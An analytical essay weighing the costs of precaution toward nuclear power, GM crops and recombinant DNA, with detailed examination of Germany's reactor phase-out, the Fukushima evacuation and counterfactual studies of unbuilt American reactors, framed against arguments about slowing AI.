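# What precaution cost in nuclear power, genetically modified crops and recombinant DNA, and whether AI risk is a similar case

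## The three scares and the argument built on them

In the late twentieth century, governments or scientists restricted nuclear power, genetically modified crops and recombinant DNA because they feared these technologies might cause harm. Recombinant DNA, the basis of genetic engineering, is DNA that researchers join together from different organisms. A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose genes someone has altered in the laboratory, often by adding genes from another species. None of the three technologies has done damage on the scale its fiercest opponents predicted. Critics of caution about artificial intelligence (AI) therefore cite them as examples of how needless fear can do harm.

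Here, a false alarm is a warning of serious harm from a technology, if that warning turns out to be wrong or greatly exaggerated. A missed warning is the opposite error, in which people ignore a real hazard or act on it too late, as they did with asbestos. A precautionary response is any ban, pause, delay or costly safety rule that comes before anyone has established the harm.

### What the critics argue

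The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the case most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He counts the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress and claims that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power. He calls the failure to build reactors on a large scale "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Similarly, he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He could be right, but he doesn't estimate how many lives more reactors would have saved, and his firm, a16z, invests in AI companies.

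The next year, in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen that appears in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), Andreessen blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. He said its creation guaranteed that nobody would build the 1,000 new American reactors President Nixon had proposed. A blogger goes further in From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress*, calling the agency a de facto ban on nuclear energy that lasted 50 years. "Ban" is too strong, because utilities finished dozens of American reactors after Congress set up the NRC in 1974, although they had ordered nearly all of them by then.

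Another critic, writing in The Daily Beast, blames doomsaying for holding back genetic engineering as well as nuclear energy. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* makes the most general version of the argument. Its evidence is a list of failed prophecies, including Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were three to one against humanity surviving the century.

Scott Aaronson draws a more modest lesson in *Should GPT exist?*, an essay from February 2023. He is a computer scientist and was then working at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He recalls that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world. He argues that by tying reactors up in bureaucracy and driving up their cost, they forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels and helped cause climate change. This makes him distrust anybody's confident scenario for AI, including the utopian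 ones, though he grants that nothing else is relevant to a person who thinks AI is likely to wipe out humanity.

### What people feared and what they restricted

Opponents of nuclear power feared meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. The restrictions came piecemeal. The United States tightened its oversight after an accident in 1979, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Japan took its reactors offline after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Germany passed a phase-out law in 2002 and shut its last reactors in 2023. The United States has since loosened nuclear safety oversight through a series of executive orders in 2025 and 2026, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

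Three accidents lie behind much of this history. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released a little radiation. The accepted death toll is zero. The release had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was far worse. Two workers died in the blast. Another 134 workers and firefighters developed acute radiation syndrome, which killed 28 of them within weeks. Little's comparison of the two largest accidents (2026) lists no such case at Fukushima. Radioactive iodine also got into milk. Doctors later found 19,233 thyroid cancers in people who had been under 18 at the time, and UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, links about a quarter of them, some 4,800, to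 the accident. Of those 4,800 cases, 15 had proved fatal by 2005. Most patients survive this cancer, so Hannah Ritchie and Pablo Rosado, in Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020), expect it to kill between 96 and 385 people eventually, and put the whole toll of Chernobyl at 300 to 500.

Some estimates are much higher. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and governments, projected up to several thousand extra cancer deaths among the most exposed people and called such projections highly uncertain. The figure usually quoted from that work is 4,000, and other estimates from the same decade range from 16,000 to 60,000. These numbers rest on the linear no-threshold model, which holds that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. Under this model, a tiny risk to each of millions of people adds up to thousands of deaths, which could not be distinguished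 from other cancer deaths in any registry. UNSCEAR has found no persuasive evidence of such deaths in the general population, but this does not prove that there were none.

An earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima that began on 11 March 2011. The Japanese government attributes one death to radiation, that of a worker who developed lung cancer. The evacuation killed far more people. More than 160,000 left their homes, some under orders and some out of fear, and by 2020 the official count of deaths from stress, removal from care homes and disrupted health services had reached 2,313. The count is rough because the tsunami had wrecked the same region, and nobody knows how many would have died had everyone stayed. Still, almost all the deaths attributed to the nuclear accident came from the precautionary response. At Chernobyl, by contrast, the Soviet authorities did too little.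 They admitted nothing for at least three days while residents kept drinking contaminated milk. A prompt warning could have prevented many of the thyroid cancers.

GM crops reached farmers on a large scale in the mid-1990s. Opponents feared the crops would sicken the people who ate them, or spread their altered genes to wild plants and upset ecosystems. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and many countries in Africa and Asia were slow to allow any. Critics of this caution most often cite Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A. Its inventors announced it in 2000, but no country approved it for farmers to grow until 2021.

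The alarm over recombinant DNA came from the scientists themselves. Some biologists worried that a harmless gut bacterium, given genes for antibiotic resistance or genes from a tumour virus, might escape from the laboratory and spread disease. They asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. This voluntary pause began in 1974, and official safety rules had replaced it by 1976.

### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

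The precautionary principle is the idea that people may, or must, act against a possible danger before science has proved it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) collects versions that differ greatly in strength. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, produced by a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible or the measures to be cost-effective, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

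Sunstein's history of the precautionary principle does not fit Andreessen's account of its origin. Sunstein traces the principle to German environmental policy in the mid-1970s, and it first gained international recognition in 1982 in the World Charter for Nature, a UN statement about the environment in general.

Sunstein considers the weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible, even obvious. He objects to the strong version, under which a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He faults this rule for giving no guidance, rather than for being too cautious. Precautions create risks too, so the rule forbids both taking them and not taking them. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on reactors is likely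 to mean more use of fossil fuels. Refusing GM crops may keep Golden Rice from children who need it.

Sunstein suggests that people fail to notice this because they consider only some of the consequences. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and vivid dangers distract them from dull ones. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, applies the same objection to AI.

The objection supports less than critics of caution would like. Sunstein says explicitly that he is not claiming the benefits of genetic modification outweigh its risks. Finding out whether they do would require adding up both.

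### How to count the cost

Anyone who claims that caution caused deaths is comparing the real world with one that never happened. Researchers call their estimate of that other world the counterfactual. For energy, the counterfactual depends mostly on displacement, the use of another technology, with its own harms, in place of the restricted one. If a country gives up a reactor and burns coal instead, the number of lives lost depends on how many people coal kills for the same amount of electricity.

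The death rates for coal and gas below come from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, which takes them from a 2007 study of European power plants by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. They include deaths from air pollution and accidents but not from climate change. The nuclear rate is the sum of 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors generated between 1965 and 2021. The last two rows repeat this calculation with higher death tolls for Chernobyl.

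| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.62 |
| Gas | 2.82 |
| Nuclear, with 433 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, with 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.07 |
| Nuclear, with 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.64 |

So even the most pessimistic of these estimates puts nuclear power's death rate at less than a quarter of that of gas. The coal figure is probably too low for the world as a whole. Multiplying the European rates for coal, oil and gas by global output gives 280,000 deaths a year from fossil-fuel electricity, whereas newer research on air pollution implies between 1.1 and 2.55 million. On that basis, Our World in Data suggests a global rate for coal of 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour. Wind and solar, at 0.04 and 0.02, are about as safe as nuclear, and the differences among the three are too small to mean much.

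Harm can be measured in units other than deaths. A life-year is one year of life that one person gains or loses. A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, with each illness weighted by its severity. The value of a statistical life expresses small changes in many people's risk of death in money. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so economists would put the value of a statistical life at $10 million.

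If coal replaces one terawatt-hour of nuclear electricity a year, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use, the table implies 24.6 extra deaths. If each victim would otherwise have lived ten more years, the loss is 246 life-years. If the smoke also gives 100 people a year of lung disease with a severity weight of 0.2, that adds 20, for a total of 266 DALYs. At $10 million per statistical life, the deaths alone come to $246 million. The ten years, the lung disease and the $10 million are round numbers for illustration. If gas replaced the nuclear electricity instead, the deaths would come to about $28 million, and if wind or solar did, they would come to almost nothing.

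The choice of unit can change which case looks worst. A child who dies for want of vitamin A may lose 60 years or more, while air pollution kills mostly older people, so counting life-years instead of deaths makes the Golden Rice case look worse relative to nuclear power. Uncertainty about the hazard can matter even more. Sunstein gives the example of a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost a little over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. That is about $40 million per life at the low estimate of lives saved and under $2 million at the high one, so if a life is valued at $10 million, the rule's benefits could be far below its cost or far above it.

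### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics who argue from these cases usually treat three claims as one: that the fear was exaggerated, that the fear caused the restriction, and that the restriction caused the loss. Any one can be true while the others are false. Applying the argument to AI requires all three, plus some reason to think that AI is similar to the older technologies in the ways that matter.

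For nuclear power, the death rates are good evidence that the fear was exaggerated, but they come from reactors built and run under safety rules, and the worst accident happened at a plant with no containment structure around the reactor. Some of the good record may be due to the rules, in which case it is weaker evidence of how safe reactors would have been under lighter rules. A fear that proved wrong may also have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, which matters to anyone who wants to blame the people who raised it.

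Some of the restriction blamed on fear may have had economic causes. Sunstein observes that European farmers have invoked precaution to hold off American competitors, who rely more on GM crops. To the extent that protectionism kept those crops out, a calmer public would have made less difference than the critics suppose. American utilities cancelled reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, when interest rates were high and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Public fear also contributed to the cancellations, but its effect is hard to isolate.

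Finally, the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. A reactor that nobody built in 1985 would very probably have displaced coal, but one that nobody builds today might have displaced solar panels, in which case not building it would lose almost no lives. The economist John Quiggin (2023), answering Andreessen, points out that the world now adds around 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as all existing nuclear capacity (though a gigawatt of panels yields far less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of reactors). For Golden Rice, it is uncertain whether farmers would have grown it and families would have eaten it. Claims about what would have happened otherwise are easiest to test where a working reactor shut down early, because researchers can look up the plant's output and something had to replace it.

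## What happened when working reactors were shut down

When a government suddenly closes a working power station, it creates a natural experiment, in which researchers can compare outcomes almost as if they had run a trial. Germany is the largest case. At the start of 2011 it had 17 working reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had planned to close them all by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the newest into the 2030s. Within days of the Fukushima meltdowns, which led some 250,000 Germans to protest, Merkel's government took eight of the older reactors offline. They never restarted. By that summer Germany had returned to the 2022 deadline, and one more reactor closed in 2015 and another in 2017.

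The cost of running the reactors had not changed. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) attributes the closures to long anti-nuclear campaigning and the sudden alarm over Fukushima, so this is a much clearer case of fear causing a restriction than the cancelled American reactors are. However, some of the older reactors would presumably have closed during the 2010s anyway under the earlier plan, and the loss from those closures goes back to a decision Germany made long before Fukushima.

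### From closed reactors to deaths

The economists Jarvis and colleagues first compared the twelve months before 15 March 2011 with the twelve months after, matching hours in which the grid needed similar amounts of power from non-renewable sources. In a typical hour, nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatt-hours, while output from hard coal rose by 2 to 3 and from gas by about 2. Output from lignite, a soft brown coal, rose by about 1 when demand was low.

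This method gets less reliable as time passes. Coal became cheaper between 2011 and 2015 while gas became more expensive, so coal plants would have run more even if every reactor had stayed open. The early data also gave only national totals for each fuel, which makes deaths harder to estimate because a coal plant near a city harms more people than the same plant in the countryside.

The economists used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017. Each record gave the output of one power plant, or the flow of electricity across one border connection, along with demand, the weather, fuel costs, the availability of other plants and the plant's own characteristics. From these inputs, the model could predict how much electricity each plant would generate in any hour from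 2010 onwards.

They then ran the model twice for the whole period. The first run used actual conditions. For the second, they subtracted from demand the electricity that the closed reactors would have supplied, assuming they ran at 80% of capacity. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the closures' effect.

The closed reactors would have produced 53.2 terawatt-hours a year. Hard-coal plants replaced 28.5 of these, gas plants 8.3 and net imports 10.2, and most of the remaining 6 must have come from lignite. German coal output stayed roughly level between 2010 and 2017 while renewable capacity more than doubled, so the extra coal does not show up as a rise in energy statistics. By this estimate, coal output would have fallen substantially if the reactors had kept running.

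On records held back from training, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their annual averages, compared with 37% and 63% for an ordinary linear regression. The annual figure matters more because the deaths depend on pollution over months and years. But the method yields no standard errors, so the results have no conventional margin of error. All the training data also come from after the first eight closures, so they don't cover how German plants behaved with 17 reactors running.

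Using official emission records for individual plants, the economists estimated that the extra coal and gas burned because of the closures raised the power sector's emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles by about 12%, and its carbon dioxide by 13%, or 36.3 million tonnes a year. For the health damage, they relied mainly on a 2018 report from Europe Beyond Coal, a campaign against coal power. The report covered only about a tenth of the plants in their data, so they gave each of the others the damage rate of the nearest plant it did cover. They estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year.

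They valued each death at $7.9 million, an estimate of the value of a statistical life for Germany, and each tonne of carbon dioxide at $50. The table gives the resulting annual costs in 2017 dollars. The items do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Effect of the closures | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
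| Higher cost of producing or importing electricity | 1.6 |
| Less accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total | 12.2 |

The economists checked their estimate of the deaths with a second method. They measured how readings at nearby air-quality monitors rose and fell with each plant's output, then applied results from a large European study of pollution and mortality. This put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths. They call the two results remarkably consistent, but that overstates the agreement, because the figures differ by a factor of two. Some of the gap is expected, because the second method counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5% of the population, and smoke travels further.

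The higher figure is consistent with older evidence about coal. At the European death rates given earlier, Germany's extra coal and gas generation would cause nearly 900 deaths a year. Pollution from the foreign plants that supplied the additional imports would add to that number.

### Why the published estimate is lower

The figures of $12 billion and 1,100 deaths come from the 2019 working paper. In the 2022 version, published under the same title, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimate the cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Currency explains little of the change, since $12.2 billion was about €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates. The new version also covers two more years (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*), and coal and imports still replace most of the lost nuclear power.

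*Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) gives the published estimate of extra carbon dioxide as roughly 11%, only slightly below the 13% in the working paper. Since deaths made up over 70% of the original total, most of the reduction in estimated cost probably comes from how the economists estimated or priced the deaths.

Tests in the working paper show how much those choices matter. With the OECD's value of a statistical life of $3 million, among the lowest published for Germany, the total falls to between $6 billion and $7 billion. Using the death estimate from the air monitors instead brings it to just under $8 billion. Both changes together bring it to about $5 billion, or €4.5 billion, which is well inside the published range. There is still a net cost under all of these choices, and even €3 billion a year is a large price for a country to pay for a safety measure.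 However, the figure of 1,100 deaths a year is not settled, since it is the higher of two estimates in a working paper.

### How likely an accident would have to be

Closing a reactor does remove the risk that it will melt down. Jarvis and colleagues therefore asked how large this risk would have to be for the closures to pay for themselves. They supposed that the reactors would otherwise have run ten years longer, until 2032, so that the policy reduced nuclear output for 21 years. At $12 billion a year, that costs about $250 billion. For the cost of an accident they used $750 billion, the upper estimate for Fukushima from the Japan Center for Economic Research. If there is either one such accident or none, the closures break even when

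probability × $750 billion = $250 billion,

which gives a probability of one in three over the 21 years. With the lower costs in the published version, the same calculation gives a probability of between 10% and 25%.

The actual risk was almost certainly far smaller. The working paper cites an estimate by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette that the world's reactors together have a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors. If its reactors were as safe as the average, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years was between about 0.4% and 1%.

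With a 1% chance of a meltdown, the closures are worth their cost only if a meltdown would cost at least $25 trillion, more than 30 times the upper estimate for Fukushima. Even using the lowest published estimate of the phase-out's cost, a meltdown would have to cost about $7 trillion.

Both results rely on risk estimates based on very few large accidents. A meltdown upwind of a German city could also do more damage than Fukushima, where the wind blew much of the fallout out to sea. A margin of tenfold or more allows for considerable error, but someone who thinks accidents are a hundred times more likely than estimated would still reject the results.

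The economists also estimated the benefit of the closures using earlier research, which had put the cost of accident risk and waste at between €1 and €4 for each megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity. They used $3, then raised it to $30 as an extreme assumption, and the benefit was still only about $2 billion a year. The figure would have to be over $200 per megawatt-hour to cancel the costs in the working paper.

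A government might still choose to close the reactors if it is willing to accept large losses to rule out a catastrophe. Jarvis and colleagues agree that this would be coherent, but they think the government would have to be extremely averse to risk. They find it more plausible that people notice a meltdown but don't notice air pollution, which slightly raises the risk of death for millions of people and can seldom be blamed for any particular death. Their explanation resembles Sunstein's account of why people overlook the risks that precautions create. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out, but the survey does not show whether better information would have changed anyone's mind.

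### Did renewables fill the gap?

Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023. They had accounted for 6.3% of public electricity generation in their final year. A year later, Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, concluded in *Status Quo* (2024) that renewables had replaced their output. Generation from fossil fuels had also fallen. In 2024, the first full year without nuclear power since 1962, lignite plants produced 8.4% less electricity than the year before, according to Fraunhofer ISE.

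To measure the effect of closing the reactors, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if they had stayed open. These figures only compare one year with the next, though defenders of the phase-out can fairly point out that the predicted surge in coal did not come in 2023. Wind and solar plants cost almost nothing to run, so they generate whenever the weather allows, and those built by 2024 would have produced about as much electricity if the reactors had kept running. The nuclear power would therefore have replaced coal, gas or imports.

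In the same year, the load on the grid also fell from 468 to about 460 terawatt-hours, partly because industry was weak, according to Clean Energy Wire, a news service on German energy policy. Germany went from exporting a net 21 terawatt-hours to importing a net 22, a swing larger than the three reactors' whole output of roughly 30 terawatt-hours. It imported this power even though it had enough plants of its own to meet demand.

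Germany had planned to close its last reactors at the end of 2022 but kept them on for three and a half months because of the energy crisis. *Postponing Germany’s nuclear phase-out* uses a model to compare this with a scenario in which they did not run. The delay cut gas-fired generation in Europe by 2.9 terawatt-hours and Germany's carbon dioxide emissions by 3.3 million tonnes. It also lowered average German electricity prices by almost €9 per megawatt-hour. Gas was exceptionally expensive at the time, so the effect on prices would have been smaller in a normal year.

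A stronger version of the objection is that the phase-out caused Germany to build renewables faster. After Fukushima, the government raised its 2020 renewables target from 30% of electricity to 35%, a difference of about 30 terawatt-hours a year. Jarvis and colleagues recalculated the cost of the phase-out on the assumption that it caused this entire increase. Their estimate fell only from $12.2 billion a year to $10.4 billion. Eight reactors closed at once, but the extra wind and solar plants would have been built gradually, so they would have replaced an average of only about 5 terawatt-hours of fossil generation a year over the period.

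The best evidence for the objection comes from Loiacono and colleagues, who followed emissions up to 2023. They built a "synthetic Germany", an average of other European countries with nuclear power, weighted to match the real Germany as closely as possible before the phase-out. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell in both after 2011, but more slowly in the real Germany. The gap grew for about six years, began to narrow in 2017 and had disappeared by 2023. They attribute the narrowing to the faster growth of German renewables and the decline of coal.

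Renuart and Li, using the same method on total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2019, had found a gap that persisted. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because most of the catching-up in the longer study came late. Even if the gap did close, that does not mean the reactors had stopped being useful, because the comparison measures the combined effect of the closures and Germany's unusually large renewables programme. If Germany would have built most of those wind and solar plants anyway, keeping the reactors could have put its emissions well below those of its synthetic twin by 2023. Closing the gap later also would not reverse the deaths caused by coal smoke in the meantime.

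Estimates of the total toll vary widely. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases without the phase-out. They also calculate that fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6% of its electricity instead of the 46.9% recorded for 2023. The campaign group WePlanet estimates 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes by March 2026 in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026).

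Both of these estimates imply about 25 deaths per million tonnes of greenhouse gas, and the 2019 working paper implies 30. The three estimates therefore differ little in how deadly the replacement power was, and much more in how much of it there was. WePlanet's figure works out at more than 60 million tonnes a year, compared with 36 million in the working paper, although WePlanet also counts the later closures. Pineda and colleagues' figure works out at less than 20 million. The higher totals are right only if coal replaced nearly all the lost nuclear power for 15 years, which is hard to believe given the evidence on imports, gas and renewables.

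### Closures in the United States and Japan

American closures involved far fewer reactors, but they show that the effects of a closure depend heavily on which fuel replaces nuclear power. San Onofre, the second-largest power plant in California, shut down in early 2012 because of faults in its steam generators. Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman used a regression model of electricity supply and demand to estimate which plants replaced it. Most of the extra power came from gas plants within the state. Their main result, as reported by Loiacono and colleagues, was that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an average of 1,030 tonnes an hour over the next twelve months, or about 9 million tonnes in all. At $35 a tonne, the climate damage was $316 million.

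Because gas kills roughly a ninth as many people as coal for the same amount of electricity, the closure in California probably caused far fewer deaths than Germany's closures. San Onofre is also weak evidence about precaution, because the plant broke down and would have needed repairs or replacement parts even if the public had been calm. It helps to show the consequences of closing a plant, but it doesn't establish whether fear played any part in the closure.

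The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, shut its nuclear plants in 1985 over safety problems, and coal replaced the lost power. *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s* (Severnini, 2017) compares places near the coal plants that raised their output with places where little changed. It finds more particle pollution and signs of lower birth weight in the worst-affected areas. Birth weight is a useful early sign of harm because it responds within months, and babies have no long history of exposure to confuse the result. However, only a few areas were badly affected, so an unrelated local change could distort the comparison. The shutdown may also have prevented some harm, since the utility had real safety problems to fix.

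As Japan's reactors went offline after Fukushima, utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effect on households in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). According to Jarvis and colleagues, they found that higher prices led people to use less energy, which substantially increased deaths during very cold weather. These deaths would be in addition to any from air pollution.

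It is hard to separate the effect of prices from everything else that happened in Japan after March 2011. For example, the authorities were urging people to save electricity, and some households may have turned down the heating for that reason. The result also may not apply to other countries. In Germany the closures raised wholesale prices by about 4%, but wholesale prices make up only about a quarter of a household's bill, so the average bill would have risen by about 1%, and few people would have gone without heating because of that.

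### The Fukushima evacuation

The evacuation around Fukushima was a different kind of precaution, and the official count of more than 2,300 deaths given earlier could be too high or too low. Toyoaki Sawano, a surgeon in the region, explains in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* that "disaster-related death" is a legal category. Bereaved families apply for compensation, and a local committee decides whether the death qualifies. Committees follow no uniform standard, and some have certified deaths without any medical evaluation. If a family never applies, the death is not counted.

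The deaths of hospital patients are easier to link to the evacuation. Sawano reports that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after staff moved them, and 17 more died within three months. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* lists kidney failure and hypothermia among the causes. Buses took these patients away from the care that was keeping them alive. The patients had not received a dangerous dose of radiation.

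*Public health after a nuclear disaster* describes a study that followed 1,215 elderly residents of care facilities until 2013. Those who left at the time of the disaster were 3.37 times as likely to die as those who stayed. The size of the effect is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is 1.66 to 6.81), but even the low end is a serious increase.

Would staying have been safer once radiation is taken into account? *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than* *the Radiation Risk?* gives a direct comparison for 191 residents and 184 staff at three nursing homes. It measures each danger by the days of life lost:

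| Scenario | Days of life lost by the whole group |
|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation on 22 March, as happened | 11,000 |
| Planned evacuation on 20 June | 27 |
| Staying, with a dose of 20 millisieverts | 1,100 |
| Staying, with a dose of 100 millisieverts | 5,800 |

A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, and most people receive two or three a year from natural sources. The rapid evacuation shortened residents' lives by almost two months on average. Even at 100 millisieverts, the group would have lost about half as much life in total by staying. The figures for the other three scenarios count only radiation, however, so the 27 days for June leave out any deaths that a slower, better-prepared move might still have caused.

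Later research suggests that the evacuation was excessive for frail people, or at least far too hasty. The evidence about everyone else is thinner. A review of radiation protection, *Should the current radiation protection paradigm and its recommendations be modified to make them more fit to protect the public in future nuclear emergencies?*, concludes that the mass evacuations after Chernobyl and Fukushima did more harm than good to "some sections of the public". Young families faced less danger from a bus journey than frail people did, and had more years ahead in which a cancer could develop. Officials also had to decide while the reactors were still out of control and without reliable measurements of local doses, so their decision could have been defensible at the time even if it looks wrong now.

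It is also debatable whether the evacuation deaths should be attributed to precaution or to nuclear power. Critics of precaution blame excessive fear, while the death rate for nuclear power in the first section includes these deaths because nobody would have evacuated if there had been no reactors at Fukushima. Anyone who counts them as deaths from precaution should subtract them from that death rate, which would make nuclear power look even safer.

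### Closing a reactor and declining to build one

All these studies concern reactors that were already paid for. Jarvis and colleagues assume that a German reactor cost about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, when the wholesale price was about $40 to $70. Keeping the reactors going longer would have required some investment, which one estimate they cite puts at €500 million per reactor, but that is far less than the price of a new one. A country that closes such a plant loses cheap electricity and recovers almost none of its original investment, while a country that decides against building one can spend the money on something else, perhaps wind turbines or gas plants.

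The German figure of about 20 deaths for each terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power cannot simply be multiplied by the output of all the reactors that countries planned but never built, partly because the replacement would differ. After a sudden closure, the grid has to rely on existing plants, and in Germany many of those burned coal. With ten or twenty years' notice, utilities can build new plants or customers can cut their demand. A decision not to build could therefore be much less deadly than a closure, or more deadly if the utility builds a coal plant instead and runs it for 40 years.

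## Estimates for the reactors that were never built

Researchers know how much electricity a closed reactor used to generate, but for reactors that were never built, they have to assume how many there would have been, which power sources they would have replaced and how many people those sources killed. They multiply these figures together, so a modest error in each can make the total several times too high or too low.

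The reactors that were built give a sense of scale. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimate that air pollution would have caused 1.84 million deaths if fossil fuels had supplied the electricity that the world's reactors had generated since 1971. That is their central estimate. Their upper estimate is over 7.5 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*. The range is wide mainly because it is uncertain how deadly the coal plants would have been.

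Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013), in *Comment on "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions"*, objected that the calculation contains errors and neglects how technologies work together in an electricity system. Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013) that they had never presumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels. Assuming that fossil fuels would have replaced nuclear power is reasonable for the years they studied, because wind and solar supplied very little electricity before 2010. The assumption is weaker for extra reactors that would be running today.

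### Three Mile Island and 200 missing reactors

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimate that the American reaction to the Three Mile Island accident led to 2.3 million deaths between 1979 and 2020. They rely on synthetic control, the method that Loiacono and colleagues used for Germany. Here a weighted combination of countries that the accident supposedly did not affect stands in for a United States without the accident:

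synthetic US fleet = w₁ × French reactors + w₂ × Japanese reactors + w₃ × Soviet reactors + …

The gap between the synthetic fleet and the real one is the estimated effect of the accident.

| Year | Actual US reactors | Synthetic US reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 |

The gap in 2020 is 188 reactors, which Poberejsky and Gex round to 200. But the synthetic fleet was already growing faster than the real one before the accident at Three Mile Island. It grew by 67 reactors during the 1970s, while the real fleet grew by 41, so at least some of the later gap probably continues a difference that the accident did not cause.

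The synthetic fleet is also oddly constructed. Poberejsky and Gex call it a weighted average of other countries, but it reaches 199 reactors by 1990, while France, which was second to the United States in 1985, had 43 that year. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the weights must add up to much more than one. The synthetic United States is therefore several countries added together or scaled up, and any building boom in France or Japan becomes a much bigger one in the estimate.

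The choice of countries matters even more. Poberejsky and Gex left out Belgium, Spain and Sweden because they too stopped expanding their fleets, and including them would "contaminate the control". Leaving them out is correct if they stopped because of Three Mile Island, but they belong in the comparison if they stopped because electricity demand was slowing or reactors were becoming too expensive. Without them, the United States is compared mostly with countries that kept building, which makes a large gap almost inevitable.

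The accident had some effect. Utilities cancelled 32 American reactors in mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three in all the years before the accident, and the NRC issued no construction permits from 1980 until 2012. But about 40% of all American cancellations came before the accident, so the industry was already in trouble.

### Reactors three times as powerful

The 200 extra reactors account for only about half of the deaths. With reactors of the usual size, Poberejsky and Gex get 1.23 million deaths. To reach 2.26 million, they assume that the size of new reactors would have grown to about 4,000 megawatts by 2020, compared with about 1,250 for those now under construction. Nuclear power would then have supplied 94% of American electricity instead of 18%, replacing all coal by 2002 and all gas by 2010.

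The evidence for these giant reactors comes from patents. Poberejsky and Gex found that patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" collapsed after 1979, and that new reactors tended to be bigger in years with more of these patents, by nearly 7 megawatts per additional patent. They used a second synthetic control to estimate how many patents were missing, then converted that number into megawatts.

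However, that patent class mostly covers devices such as nuclear batteries, which draw a little power from decaying isotopes. Patents for reactors and nuclear power plants belong to two other classes, and neither had a statistically significant link with reactor size. The correlation could easily arise because nuclear batteries and power reactors both boomed in the 1960s and 1970s. Reactor size also levelled off at around 1,000 megawatts in countries that kept building reactors, including France and Japan. Poberejsky and Gex would attribute this to the loss of American research, but it could equally mean that larger units were no longer worthwhile. A grid needs enough spare capacity to cover the loss of its largest unit, which is much harder if that unit produces 4,000 megawatts.

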